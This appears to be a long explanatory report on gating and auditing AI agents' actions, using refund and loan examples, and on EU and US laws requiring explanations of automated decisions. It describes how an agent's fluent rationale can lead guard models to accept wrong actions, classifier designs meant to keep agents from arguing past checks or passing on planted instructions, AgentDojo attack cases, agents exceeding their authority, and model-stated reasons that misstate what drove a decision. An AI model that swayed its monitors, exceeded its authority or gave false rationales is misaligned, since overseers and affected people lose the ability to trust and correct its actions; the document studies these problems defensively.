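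The reasons were less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, once estimated a 42% chance of winning where it needed only 16.7%. It correctly restated the rule that this meant raising the bet, but then decided only to match the bet because its hand was of "marginal strength". Such misapplications of its own rule made up about a third of the mistakes Wang could classify, and all but one of the 218 were on the cautious side. The share was only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the problem varies a lot between models.

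At the refund desk, the same habit might produce an explanation that correctly states the $200 limit and the $180 amount but still concludes that a manager is needed. A busy reader could easily miss that contradiction in a fluent paragraph, but a program can find it if the limit, amount and decision are in separate fields.

Ng and colleagues distinguish between hard and soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a program can check it against something outside the agent, such as a payment record or a repeated software test. It is soft if accepting it means trusting text the model produced, so a chain of thought is soft no matter how detailed it is.

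### Keeping the agent's rationale away from the gate

Soft evidence can do harm when it's wrong, because a fluent rationale can lead a guard model to the wrong decision. For example, PolicyGuard's verifier wrongly accepted the agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how including the reasoning behind an answer affects models that judge answers to factual questions. In one test, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. A small judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of the answers when given them alone, and 88.0% when also given the reasoning.

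Stronger judges often did better with the reasoning, because they found errors in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% of the same answers without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, and its verdicts became more accurate overall. But when a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. A guard may therefore judge better when it reads a weaker agent's reasoning, but worse when it reads a stronger agent's. Companies tend to put their best model in the agent and a cheaper one in the gate, so showing the gate the agent's reasoning may make its judgments worse.

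Anthropic's auto mode shows its classifier only user messages and tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's own messages so that the agent couldn't argue that an action is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and left out tool results mainly to keep out planted instructions.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its authority. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and it added the agent's messages and the tool results in the same test, so it isn't clear which made the classifier worse.

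The drawback of this design is that the classifier has no record of where a value came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Hiding the rationale from the gate also leaves the manager and the auditor without an explanation.

### Claims that the server can check

Zhu and Wang keep the explanation but give it no authority. Their agent fills in a form with eight kinds of claim, and the server (the retailer's own software, which the agent doesn't control) compares them with facts it holds. For a $180 refund on a damaged lamp, the form might look like this:

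| Claim | What the agent enters | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Refund for a damaged item | Its own record of the request |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | The tools approved for this request |
| Policy basis | R5, automatic | The rules in force now |
| Expected effect | One refund of up to $180 to card 4417 | The call's arguments and the limits of the request |
| Risk | Medium | The retailer's own risk rating |
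| Uncertainty | Low | Nothing |
| Untrusted sources | A photo the customer uploaded | Its record of outside material in the conversation |
| Evidence | Fingerprints of the request, the policy and the call | Fingerprints of the current versions |

A fingerprint, or digest, is a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone edits the document. If the retailer has just changed the policy, the agent's fingerprint no longer matches, so the server can detect that the explanation relies on an old version. The form can also include a short summary in ordinary words, which can't affect the verdict.

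Each comparison leads to one of three verdicts. A match gives "allow". A contradiction about something essential gives "deny", for example if the agent names the wrong order, cites a rule that doesn't apply or leaves out an untrusted source. Something doubtful or incomplete gives "review", which is Zhu and Wang's word for escalation. An agent that rates a risky call as low-risk goes to review, since this may be an honest mistake. So does a call for which the server can't obtain one of its own facts. (R7 in the refund contract is stricter and blocks the call.)

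The most restrictive verdict wins. If allow < review < deny, then

`final verdict = max(authorisation, explanation check, effect controls)`

where authorisation covers the ordinary permission rules and effect controls are the last checks before execution, such as a trial run. A maximum can't be lower than any of its parts, so the explanation can tighten a decision but never loosen it. If R5 sends a $900 refund to a manager, a perfect explanation still leaves it with the manager. If the contract would allow a $64 refund but the explanation names somebody else's order, the gate denies the call.

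The agent's declared uncertainty can also make the check stricter but not looser. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the call goes to review, but declaring low uncertainty changes nothing because the server can't confirm it.

#### Four refunds

For amounts and other numerical limits, the central rule is

`payload ≤ claim ≤ intent`

The payload is the amount in the actual call, the claim is the most the agent says it will pay, and the intent is the most the recorded request allows. Zhu and Wang assume that the server already has a correct record of the intent. At a refund desk, the intent can't come from the customer's message, because a customer can ask for any amount. The price of the returned item would be a better source.

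| Payload | Claim | Intent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $180 | $180 | Allow | The amounts agree, and the total is under $200. |
| $1,800 | $180 | $180 | Deny | The call would pay ten times what the agent claimed. |
| $1,800 | $1,800 | $180 | Deny | The agent described the call accurately, but the request doesn't cover it. |
| $900 | $900 | $900 | Review | The amounts agree, but R5 requires a manager. |

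On its own, R5 would have sent both $1,800 refunds to a manager, who might have approved them. The explanation check denies them first.

However, both calls also exceed the recorded intent, so a gate that compared the payload directly with the intent would have stopped them without any explanation from the agent. Since the server holds all the important facts, it is unclear what the claim adds.

Checking an action against the agent's explanation helps most when the recorded intent is loose. Suppose a customer returns one drawer from a $2,000 furniture order, and the server records only the order total as the limit. The agent claims it will refund $180 for the drawer but enters $1,800 in the call. That amount is within the recorded limit, so only a comparison with the claim reveals the error. This works only if the agent doesn't make the same mistake in both the claim and the call, and Zhu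 and Wang acknowledge that errors in the plan and the explanation are likely to occur together when one model writes both.

Requiring an explanation can also block legitimate work. If the payload contains the correct amount, $180, but the agent writes $108 in the claim, the gate denies a refund that the policy permits. The refund contract limits this problem by requiring explanations only for high-stakes calls.

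### How the check performed

Zhu and Wang compared four versions of the check on 136 scenarios they wrote. The scenarios covered eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense, exporting records or deleting a record. In 96 scenarios, the explanation or the call contradicted a fact on the server. In 32, something was uncertain or incomplete, and the remaining eight had no problems.

| What the gate requires | Contradictions allowed (of 96) | Uncertain cases allowed (of 32) |
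|---|---|---|
| Any written justification | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A form with all fields filled in | 57.3% | 15.6% |
| A form whose claims match the payload | 36.5% | 15.6% |
| The full check against the server's facts | 0% | 0% |

The written justification did not stop any actions. Three of the eight kinds of task were high-risk and went to review regardless of what the agent wrote. In the other five, every contradiction got through, which accounts for the 62.5% figure. Requiring a complete form helped a lot with incomplete explanations but hardly at all with false ones, since a false claim can be well formatted. Comparing the claims with the payload caught wrong tools, wrong records and wrong amounts, but missed cases where the claim and the call matched and both went beyond the request.

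Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and expected verdicts to the same specification that the full check implements, so its perfect score of 0% mainly shows that the program has no obvious bugs. The other percentages depend on which contradictions they chose to include. The comparison is better at showing what each weaker version can't detect than at estimating how often it would fail at a real company.

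#### Results with real models

In July 2026, Zhu and Wang had four models fill in the form for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The gate reached the intended verdict in 71 of 96 first attempts, including every attempt by GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B. Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model, produced a valid form in only 2 of 24 attempts, and 8 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 24 attempts failed because of the hosting service.

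When the models retried with feedback, the total fell to 66. Three attempts improved and eight got worse, partly because the models also had to revise forms that had already led to the right verdict. A retailer should therefore limit how often an agent may rewrite its explanation.

None of the 64 attempts that should have been denied ended in "allow". That is reassuring about the software, but the server could detect that those calls exceeded the request, so no explanation could have changed the outcome. The prompt also gave the models all the relevant facts and instructed them to describe the action truthfully. Nobody tested a model that tried to deceive the check.

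Zhu and Wang also adapted 23 proposed banking actions from AgentDojo, 12 of them attacks. Every version of the check kept all 12 attacks from going ahead immediately, because bank transfers are high-risk and went to review anyway. The full check denied them outright because they weren't part of the user's task. Denying them outright helps if managers are busy, since a manager can still approve an attack by mistake during review.

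#### What happens after approval

The test closest to normal use connected the check to an existing agent gateway. With a free-form justification, all 48 contradictory calls reached the point where the gateway creates a draft for approval, and with the full check none did. But no call went past the draft. Zhu and Wang require the gate to read all the facts again after a person approves, because the policy or the order may have changed in the meantime. They didn't test this step, which a $900 refund depends on.

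A $900 refund is still high-stakes after the manager has approved it, so running the same formula again returns "review" again, and the refund never goes out. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) handles this more neatly by treating the approval as an obligation attached to the call. The manager's approval meets that obligation but can't override a denial from any other rule. In the refund contract, a manager could then release a $900 refund under R5 but couldn't redirect it to a new card, because R3 would still block it.

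No human took part in any of the tests, so nobody measured whether people understand the records either. The code isn't public, and both researchers work at Accentrust, which maintains the gateway software used in the draft test. The design is sensible, and its guarantee that explanations can't widen permissions follows from simple mathematics, but its value at a working refund desk is still unproven.

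### Records that an auditor can rely on

An explanation can satisfy the gate and still be useless in a later audit. Suppose the retailer's log contains the entry "large refund approved by manager". Without the amount, an auditor can't tell whether the manager approved $900 or $90. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats the question as undecidable when such a field is missing, which is more honest than counting the case as compliant. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls for tying each approval to the arguments that determine the action's effect, which at the refund desk are the order, the amount and the card.

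Kaul and colleagues propose a signed receipt for every decision. It contains the call, the exact version of each policy, the verdict of each authority and the final outcome. The agent signs the receipt first, then the gate signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. Anyone with the public keys and the old policy files can check that nobody has altered the receipt, then run the decision again to see if they get the same verdict. Kaul and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

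Signatures don't show that the records are complete. If a refund bypassed the gate, the gate has no receipt for it, and the existing receipts still pass inspection. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore calls for a record that the audited party doesn't write. For the retailer, this could be the bank's list of card refunds. If the bank lists 5,001 refunds for a day and the gate has 5,000 receipts, one refund bypassed the gate.

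A signed approval also doesn't prove that the approver reviewed the action. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the example of a manager approving an order. The record supports only the claim that somebody recorded an approval, and protects against later denial or alteration.

The word "verified" causes similar confusion. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that anyone using it also state who or what did the checking, on which evidence, and how separate the checker was from the agent. A manager who sees "card verified" is relying on the refund agent if the agent looked up the card and wrote that itself, but on the payment system if the gate read the card directly from that system.

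Some of the information an auditor wants is private, so Zhu and Wang store fingerprints of the customer's messages and documents instead of the text. This keeps personal details out of a log that many employees can read, but the auditor can check a fingerprint only if the retailer has kept the original. The short free-text summary can also leak private details, and the tests covered only an obvious case.

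### A complete record for a $900 refund

A customer writes that a $900 dining table arrived with a split top and uploads a photo. The agent proposes a full refund. The record below combines Zhu and Wang's claims with the rules of the refund contract and the approval that followed. It also shows whether the payment went through, because a decision and its execution are separate facts, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes.

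**Explanation record 7731**

- **Proposed call.** `issue_refund`, order 58213, $900.00, card 4417. Proposed at 14:02 on 6 October 2026 by the refund agent, configuration 12.
- **Policy.** Refund agent contract, version 1.
- **Agent's summary (not checked).** "The table arrived damaged and the customer wants a full refund."

| Field | Agent's claim | Server's fact and its source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
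| Intent | Refund for one damaged table | Return request for one table, price $900 (returns system) | Match |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | Approved for return requests (contract) | Match |
| Policy basis | R5, manager required | No earlier refunds, total $900, manager required (refund history) | Match |
| Expected effect | One refund of up to $900 to card 4417 | Call for $900 to card 4417, which paid $900 for the order (payment system) | Match |
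| Risk | High | High-stakes under R8 (contract) | Match |
| Uncertainty | High, because only the customer's message and photo show the damage | None available | Review |
| Untrusted sources | One uploaded photo | One uploaded photo (conversation log) | Match |
| Evidence | Fingerprints of the request, contract and call | The same fingerprints, current at 14:02 (gate) | Match |

- **Other rules.** R1: the customer had logged in, and the order is theirs. R2: the customer clicked to confirm $900 to card 4417 at 14:01. R3: the card is the one that paid. R4: the refund doesn't exceed the price. R6: doesn't apply. R7: the gate read all records at 14:02.
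- **Verdict.** Authorisation: review. Explanation check: review. Effect controls: allow. Final verdict: review, held for a manager.
- **Not established.** Whether the table was damaged on arrival.
- **Approval.** Manager 07 approved order 58213, $900.00, card 4417 at 14:31. Reason given: "Split visible in photo."
- **Second check.** The gate read all records again at 14:32 and found no changes. The approval met the requirement in R5, and no other rule blocked the call.
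- **Outcome.** The payment system reported $900.00 paid to card 4417 at 14:32, reference P-99120.
- **Signatures.** Agent and gate at 14:02, manager at 14:31, gate at 14:32.

The second check is required here because the manager took 29 minutes to approve the payment, and R7 accepts only records that the gate has read within the last five minutes. If a colleague had refunded $300 on the same order by phone in the meantime, the total would have reached $1,200, and R4 would have blocked the payment despite the manager's approval.

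The uncertainty field is probably the most useful thing the agent contributes. The server can confirm the price, the card and the refund history without the agent, but it has no record of the table's condition. The agent states that the evidence of damage is a message and a photo, so the manager knows that the damage is the one claim left to check.

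## What the law requires to be explained to the person affected

The record of the $900 refund is mainly for the manager and the auditor. A retail customer rarely has a legal right to that much detail, because laws that require explanations mostly cover decisions with more serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan, a job or a home.

Suppose an applicant asks for a personal loan of 12,000 (in euros or dollars, depending on the law), to be repaid at 300 a month over four years. The lender's agent reads the application and the credit report, then calls a program that tests whether the applicant can afford the loan. The applicant earns 3,000 a month and already pays 990 towards other debts. The new loan would raise that to 1,290, or 43% of income, which is above the lender's limit of 40%, so the agent recommends a refusal. Under Rule 14 of the lender's policy contract, the gate holds every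 refusal for a loan officer, and an officer clicks "confirm" on this one the next day.

### The AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. A lender that uses a system for this is its "deployer" under the Act.

Article 86 lets the applicant ask the lender for an explanation. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets three conditions:

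- The lender based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. (Systems for critical infrastructure don't count.)
- The decision has legal effects for the applicant, or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The lender then owes a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the system didn't decide alone, so the officer's click doesn't remove it. The Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, takes this to mean consumers must be able to challenge the decision. A letter saying "we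 refused your loan after an AI-assisted assessment" wouldn't let them do that.

#### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's high-risk duties, but not Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, moves the start of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

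Even so, the applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The lender can argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nothing can trigger Article 86. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already names credit assessment. The lender's argument is probably stronger, because the listed uses become high-risk only through the classification rules.

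A second obstacle, which could last longer, is the European Union's rewritten grace period for existing systems. For a high-risk system already in service when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its "operators" only if the design changes significantly after that date. The Act counts deployers as operators, and vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from a Bavarian business association, applies the grace period to both providers and deployers. Read literally, this exempts the lender from Article 86 as well as from the postponed duties. An agent that entered service in 2026 could then stay exempt after December 2027, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it. But companies often replace the model inside an agent, and it would be hard to argue that this leaves the design unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in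 any case.

#### Logs and human oversight

The postponed duties include those that would help a lender produce an explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes interpreting their output, overriding them, and staying alert to the tendency to trust them too much.

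Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

None of these articles requires the log to contain the reason for a decision. A lender could record that the agent requested the credit report at 10:04 and proposed a refusal at 10:05, and still be unable to explain the refusal. To explain it, the lender needs a separate record of the facts and the test behind the decision.

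### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

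Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both articles in cases about credit scores.

#### What counts as a decision

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

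The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give the loan. Otherwise, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

This reasoning applies only partly to the loan agent, because the same lender runs the agent and employs the officer, so the applicant can ask the lender about both. But the test depends on how closely the outcome follows the automated output. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the lender's officers confirm nearly every refusal the agent recommends, a court could well treat the recommendation as the decision.

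#### What the company has to explain

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could ask for a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would help an ordinary person understand the result.

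The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For the loan, the lender could explain that the application would have passed the affordability test if existing debt payments had been 900 a month or less. At 900, total monthly payments including the new loan would be 1,200, exactly 40% of income.

A lender can't refuse the request just by claiming a trade secret. If it considers its 40% limit confidential, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the lender's interest against the applicant's.

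#### Proposed changes

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change, the amendment would change the article from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

Member states may not accept this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents their governments, had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position would let companies treat access requests as excessive if they can show abusive intent, for example when someone sends many identical requests just to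 cause harm. A loan applicant who asks once for the reason is unlikely to be affected. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, so the existing articles still apply.

#### Consumer loans

The EU's newer consumer credit directive, (EU) 2023/2225, fits the loan more closely. National laws that implement it apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their side, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The processing only has to be involved in the assessment, so the officer's click doesn't remove these rights.

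Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An AlgoSoc contribution argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR. It probably adds even less for consumer loans, because the Consumer Credit Directive also covers cases in which a person makes the final decision. Article 86 should matter more in areas such as hiring, where a manager may decide with an AI system's help and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply.

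### The United States

#### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer. A lender must tell the applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

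The regulation explicitly rejects two kinds of answer as too vague. A lender can't just say that it refused because of its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. The official commentary gives further guidance:

- The reasons have to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of a car counted against them, the notice has to mention the age of the car.
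- If one fact leads to an automatic refusal, the lender has to disclose that fact.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

In some ways these rules require less than the European ones. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the result. "Excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason on the regulation's sample form, would probably be enough for this loan. But the lender has to send the reasons, or a notice of the applicant's right to them, without waiting for a request.

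The gate has to work within the same deadline, because the 30 days keep running while it holds a recommendation. If the lender received the completed application on 1 December and the refusal waits in an officer's queue until mid-January, the lender has broken the rule even if the officer then makes the right decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't use a model so opaque that the lender can't give specific reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, which requires specific reasons with or without them.

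#### California

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must notify people before it uses the technology. If a person asks, the business must also explain the logic that produced the output about them and how it used that output in its decision. In many cases, people can also opt out.

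The rules may not apply to this loan. The privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial privacy and covers most of the information a consumer gives a lender. The rules would apply more readily to a landlord's AI agent that recommends rejecting a tenant.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the replacement, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

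Colorado's new AI law drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A violation can cost up to $20,000. Companies will have to explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, according to *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) from Bright Defense, which sells compliance services.

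*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, adds that people can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But only the attorney general can enforce the law. Many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions are exempt, so a lender would have to check whether it is among them.

### What the lender has to store

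In the loan case, most of these duties come down to the same few facts. The table assumes that each law applies.

| Law | Stored facts that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The income, debts and loan payment used. The affordability test and the 40% limit. The changes that would have altered the result. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What the agent did, what the officer did, and the main element of the decision, which is 43% against a limit of 40%. |
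| Consumer credit directive | The same facts, plus the applicant's comments and the result of any review. |
| Regulation B | The principal reason and the data behind it. The dates of the completed application and the notice. |
| California | The agent's output about this applicant, how it produced the output, and how the lender used it. |
| Colorado, from 2027 | That the lender used an agent, the personal data the agent relied on, the reason for the refusal, and any correction or human review. |

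An explanation record like the one for the refund could hold all of this, with the affordability test added to the facts that the server checks. The lender then has to turn the record into a letter that the applicant can understand. For example:

"We refused your loan because your monthly debt payments would have been 43% of your income, and our limit is 40%. We used an income of 3,000 and existing payments of 990. You would have passed this test with existing payments of 900 or less, or with a loan of about 8,400 over the same period. Our AI system gathered these figures and recommended the refusal, and a loan officer confirmed it. You can correct the figures or ask for a review."

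The applicant can act on the letter. For example, if they paid off a car loan last month, they can send proof and ask the lender to calculate again.

Regulation B also requires the lender to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying them of the decision. Deleting everything after the AI Act's minimum of six months would break this American rule, and so would keeping only a fingerprint of the application.

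#### "Blocked by rule 14"

The gate held the agent's recommendation under rule 14, but the applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan. Rule 14 would have applied whatever the reason for the refusal, so the applicant can't learn anything about their finances from the rule number.

Citing a rule number in the refusal letter would not be enough, even if the lender put the 40% limit itself into the contract as a numbered rule. The number would be closer to the real reason, but under Regulation B a reference to an internal policy is too vague, and the lender has to disclose the specific fact behind an automatic refusal. Under Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the applicant should also be able to understand how the lender used their data. The letter should therefore give the rule's content and the facts that triggered it, and the rule number should go in the record, where an auditor can look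 it up.

#### The agent's own explanation

Suppose the agent attached this rationale to its recommendation: "The applicant's short time in their present job and overall risk profile make this loan inadvisable." The application actually failed because of the debt payments, and the affordability program doesn't use length of employment. The rationale still sounds plausible because the applicant did change jobs four months ago.

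If the lender copies the sentence into its letter, the applicant may wait a year in the same job, apply again with the same debts, and get the same refusal. The lender would also be citing a factor it didn't score, which Regulation B doesn't allow. A model's stated reasons often differ from what shaped its output, so the lender has to check them before treating them as the factors it considered.

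This is harder if the model weighs the whole application itself, with no separate program making the calculation. The record may then contain every input without showing which ones mattered. The lender could rerun the application many times, changing one fact each time. If lowering the debt payments to 900 usually turns the refusal into an approval, and adding two years at the present job doesn't, the debts are probably the main reason. Such tests are better evidence than the rationale, but the model's answers may vary between runs, and changing one fact at a time can miss reasons that work only in combination. It is simpler to have the agent collect the documents and a fixed test decide affordability.

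### Who decides when a person only confirms

The lender is legally responsible for the refusal in every version of this case, because an agent isn't a legal person. It is less clear whether the law should treat the officer's click as a human decision or the agent's recommendation as an automated one. The answer determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies and which reasons the lender has to give.

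European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the automated result. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A Dutch appeal court applied similar reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

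These sources make it fairly clear that an officer who reads the file, calls the applicant and sometimes overrules the agent is making a decision, while one who confirms 200 refusals an hour is not. Most officers will be somewhere in between, perhaps spending two minutes on a summary that the agent wrote and agreeing with it 97 times out of 100. Under SCHUFA's "draws strongly" test, this may still count as an automated decision, but that case concerned a score from an outside company. The Court hasn't said how much independent checking an employee must do when the recommendation comes from the employer's own system.

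California's more specific rules count a human as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the officer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Colorado's wording makes the officer's involvement largely irrelevant, since a recommendation can materially influence a decision even if the officer considers it carefully.

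Regulation B raises the same problem by requiring accurate reasons. Under its commentary, when a person judges an application, the reasons given must come from the factors that person actually reviewed. A letter listing everything in the file would misdescribe the decision if the officer looked only at the agent's summary. If the officer accepted the affordability result but refused the application mainly because of a recent bankruptcy, the letter must mention the bankruptcy, even if the agent's record doesn't.

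The lender should therefore store the officer's click confirming a refusal, along with what the officer opened, what they changed and the reason they gave in their own words. It should also track how often its officers overrule the agent. A low rate may only mean that the agent is usually right, but it makes independent judgment harder to demonstrate, and people tend to approve most of what software puts in front of them. Until courts decide the cases between automatic confirmation and independent judgment, the lender would be safer treating every confirmed refusal as an automated decision and offering a review by a second officer who hasn't seen the agent's recommendation.

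## Choosing between allowing, asking a person and refusing

When a gate can't decide whether to allow an action, the usual answer is to hold it for a person to review. Each review takes someone's time and works only if that person looks closely. For example, a loan officer who confirms 200 refusals an hour gives the lender little legal protection and probably catches few mistakes. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to choose which actions are worth a person's time.

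### Testing the stakes

The choice depends most on whether anyone can undo the action. The retailer can cancel a refund that is still waiting in its payment system, but once the money is on a stranger's card, the retailer has to rely on the stranger to return it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rollback, a traditional tool for overseeing software, may be impossible after an agent has taken an irreversible action.

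The next factor is the size of the possible loss. Anthropic graded coding sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. This scale combines the size of a loss with the chance of undoing it. The two need different remedies, because a limit on the amount makes a loss smaller and a waiting period makes it reversible.

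Anthropic used a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Refund the kettle to my card" authorises one refund, while "please sort this out" leaves the agent to guess which action the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that practitioners judge an agent's request partly by whether it fits the task they gave it. The paper recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may technically do from what the user meant it to do.

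The last test is whether the action decides something about a person, such as a loan, a job, or an account closed on suspicion of fraud. Much of the loss then falls on someone who had no say in the contract, and the law may require a real human decision. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) gives the example of a hospital agent whose proposals to change a patient's treatment plan always go to a clinician.

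At the refund desk, the tests might come out like this:

| Call | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss | Did the customer ask for it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Very small | Yes, by asking about it | Allow |
| Refund $64 to the card that paid | Only if the customer pays it back | $64 | Yes | Allow |
| Refund $900 to the card that paid | Only if the customer pays it back | $900 | Yes | Ask a manager |
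| Close an account | Not after the retailer erases the history | Order history, store credit | Perhaps only "I'm done with you people" | Ask a manager |
| Refund $900 to a new card | Rarely | $900, and the real customer still has a claim | Perhaps an impostor did | Refuse |

Version 1 of the refund contract requires the agent to explain an account closure but not to get a manager's approval, which looks too lenient. The retailer could require that approval, or it could keep closed accounts for 30 days so that customers can get them back. The second option is probably cheaper, and the agent could then close accounts without asking anyone.

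### What each choice costs

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and B the value of the action if it is legitimate. Asking a person costs c. The person stops a share h of harmful actions and wrongly rejects a share r of legitimate ones. The expected costs are:

- **Allow:** `pL`
- **Ask:** `c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)rB`
- **Refuse:** `(1 − p)B`

Asking a person takes the reviewer's time, lets through any harm the reviewer misses, and blocks any legitimate work the reviewer rejects. The tests of stakes affect L and p. L is smaller when someone can reverse the loss, and p is smaller when the user has given a clear instruction. Comparisons of this kind go back to Eric Horvitz's models of when software should offer its services, which *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites as a forerunner.

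In an example with invented numbers, 1% of actions of a certain kind are harmful, and each harmful action causes a $2,000 loss. Each legitimate action is worth $30, asking a person costs $2, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of legitimate actions.

| Choice | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| Allow | $20.00 |
| Refuse | $29.70 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions | $20.17 |
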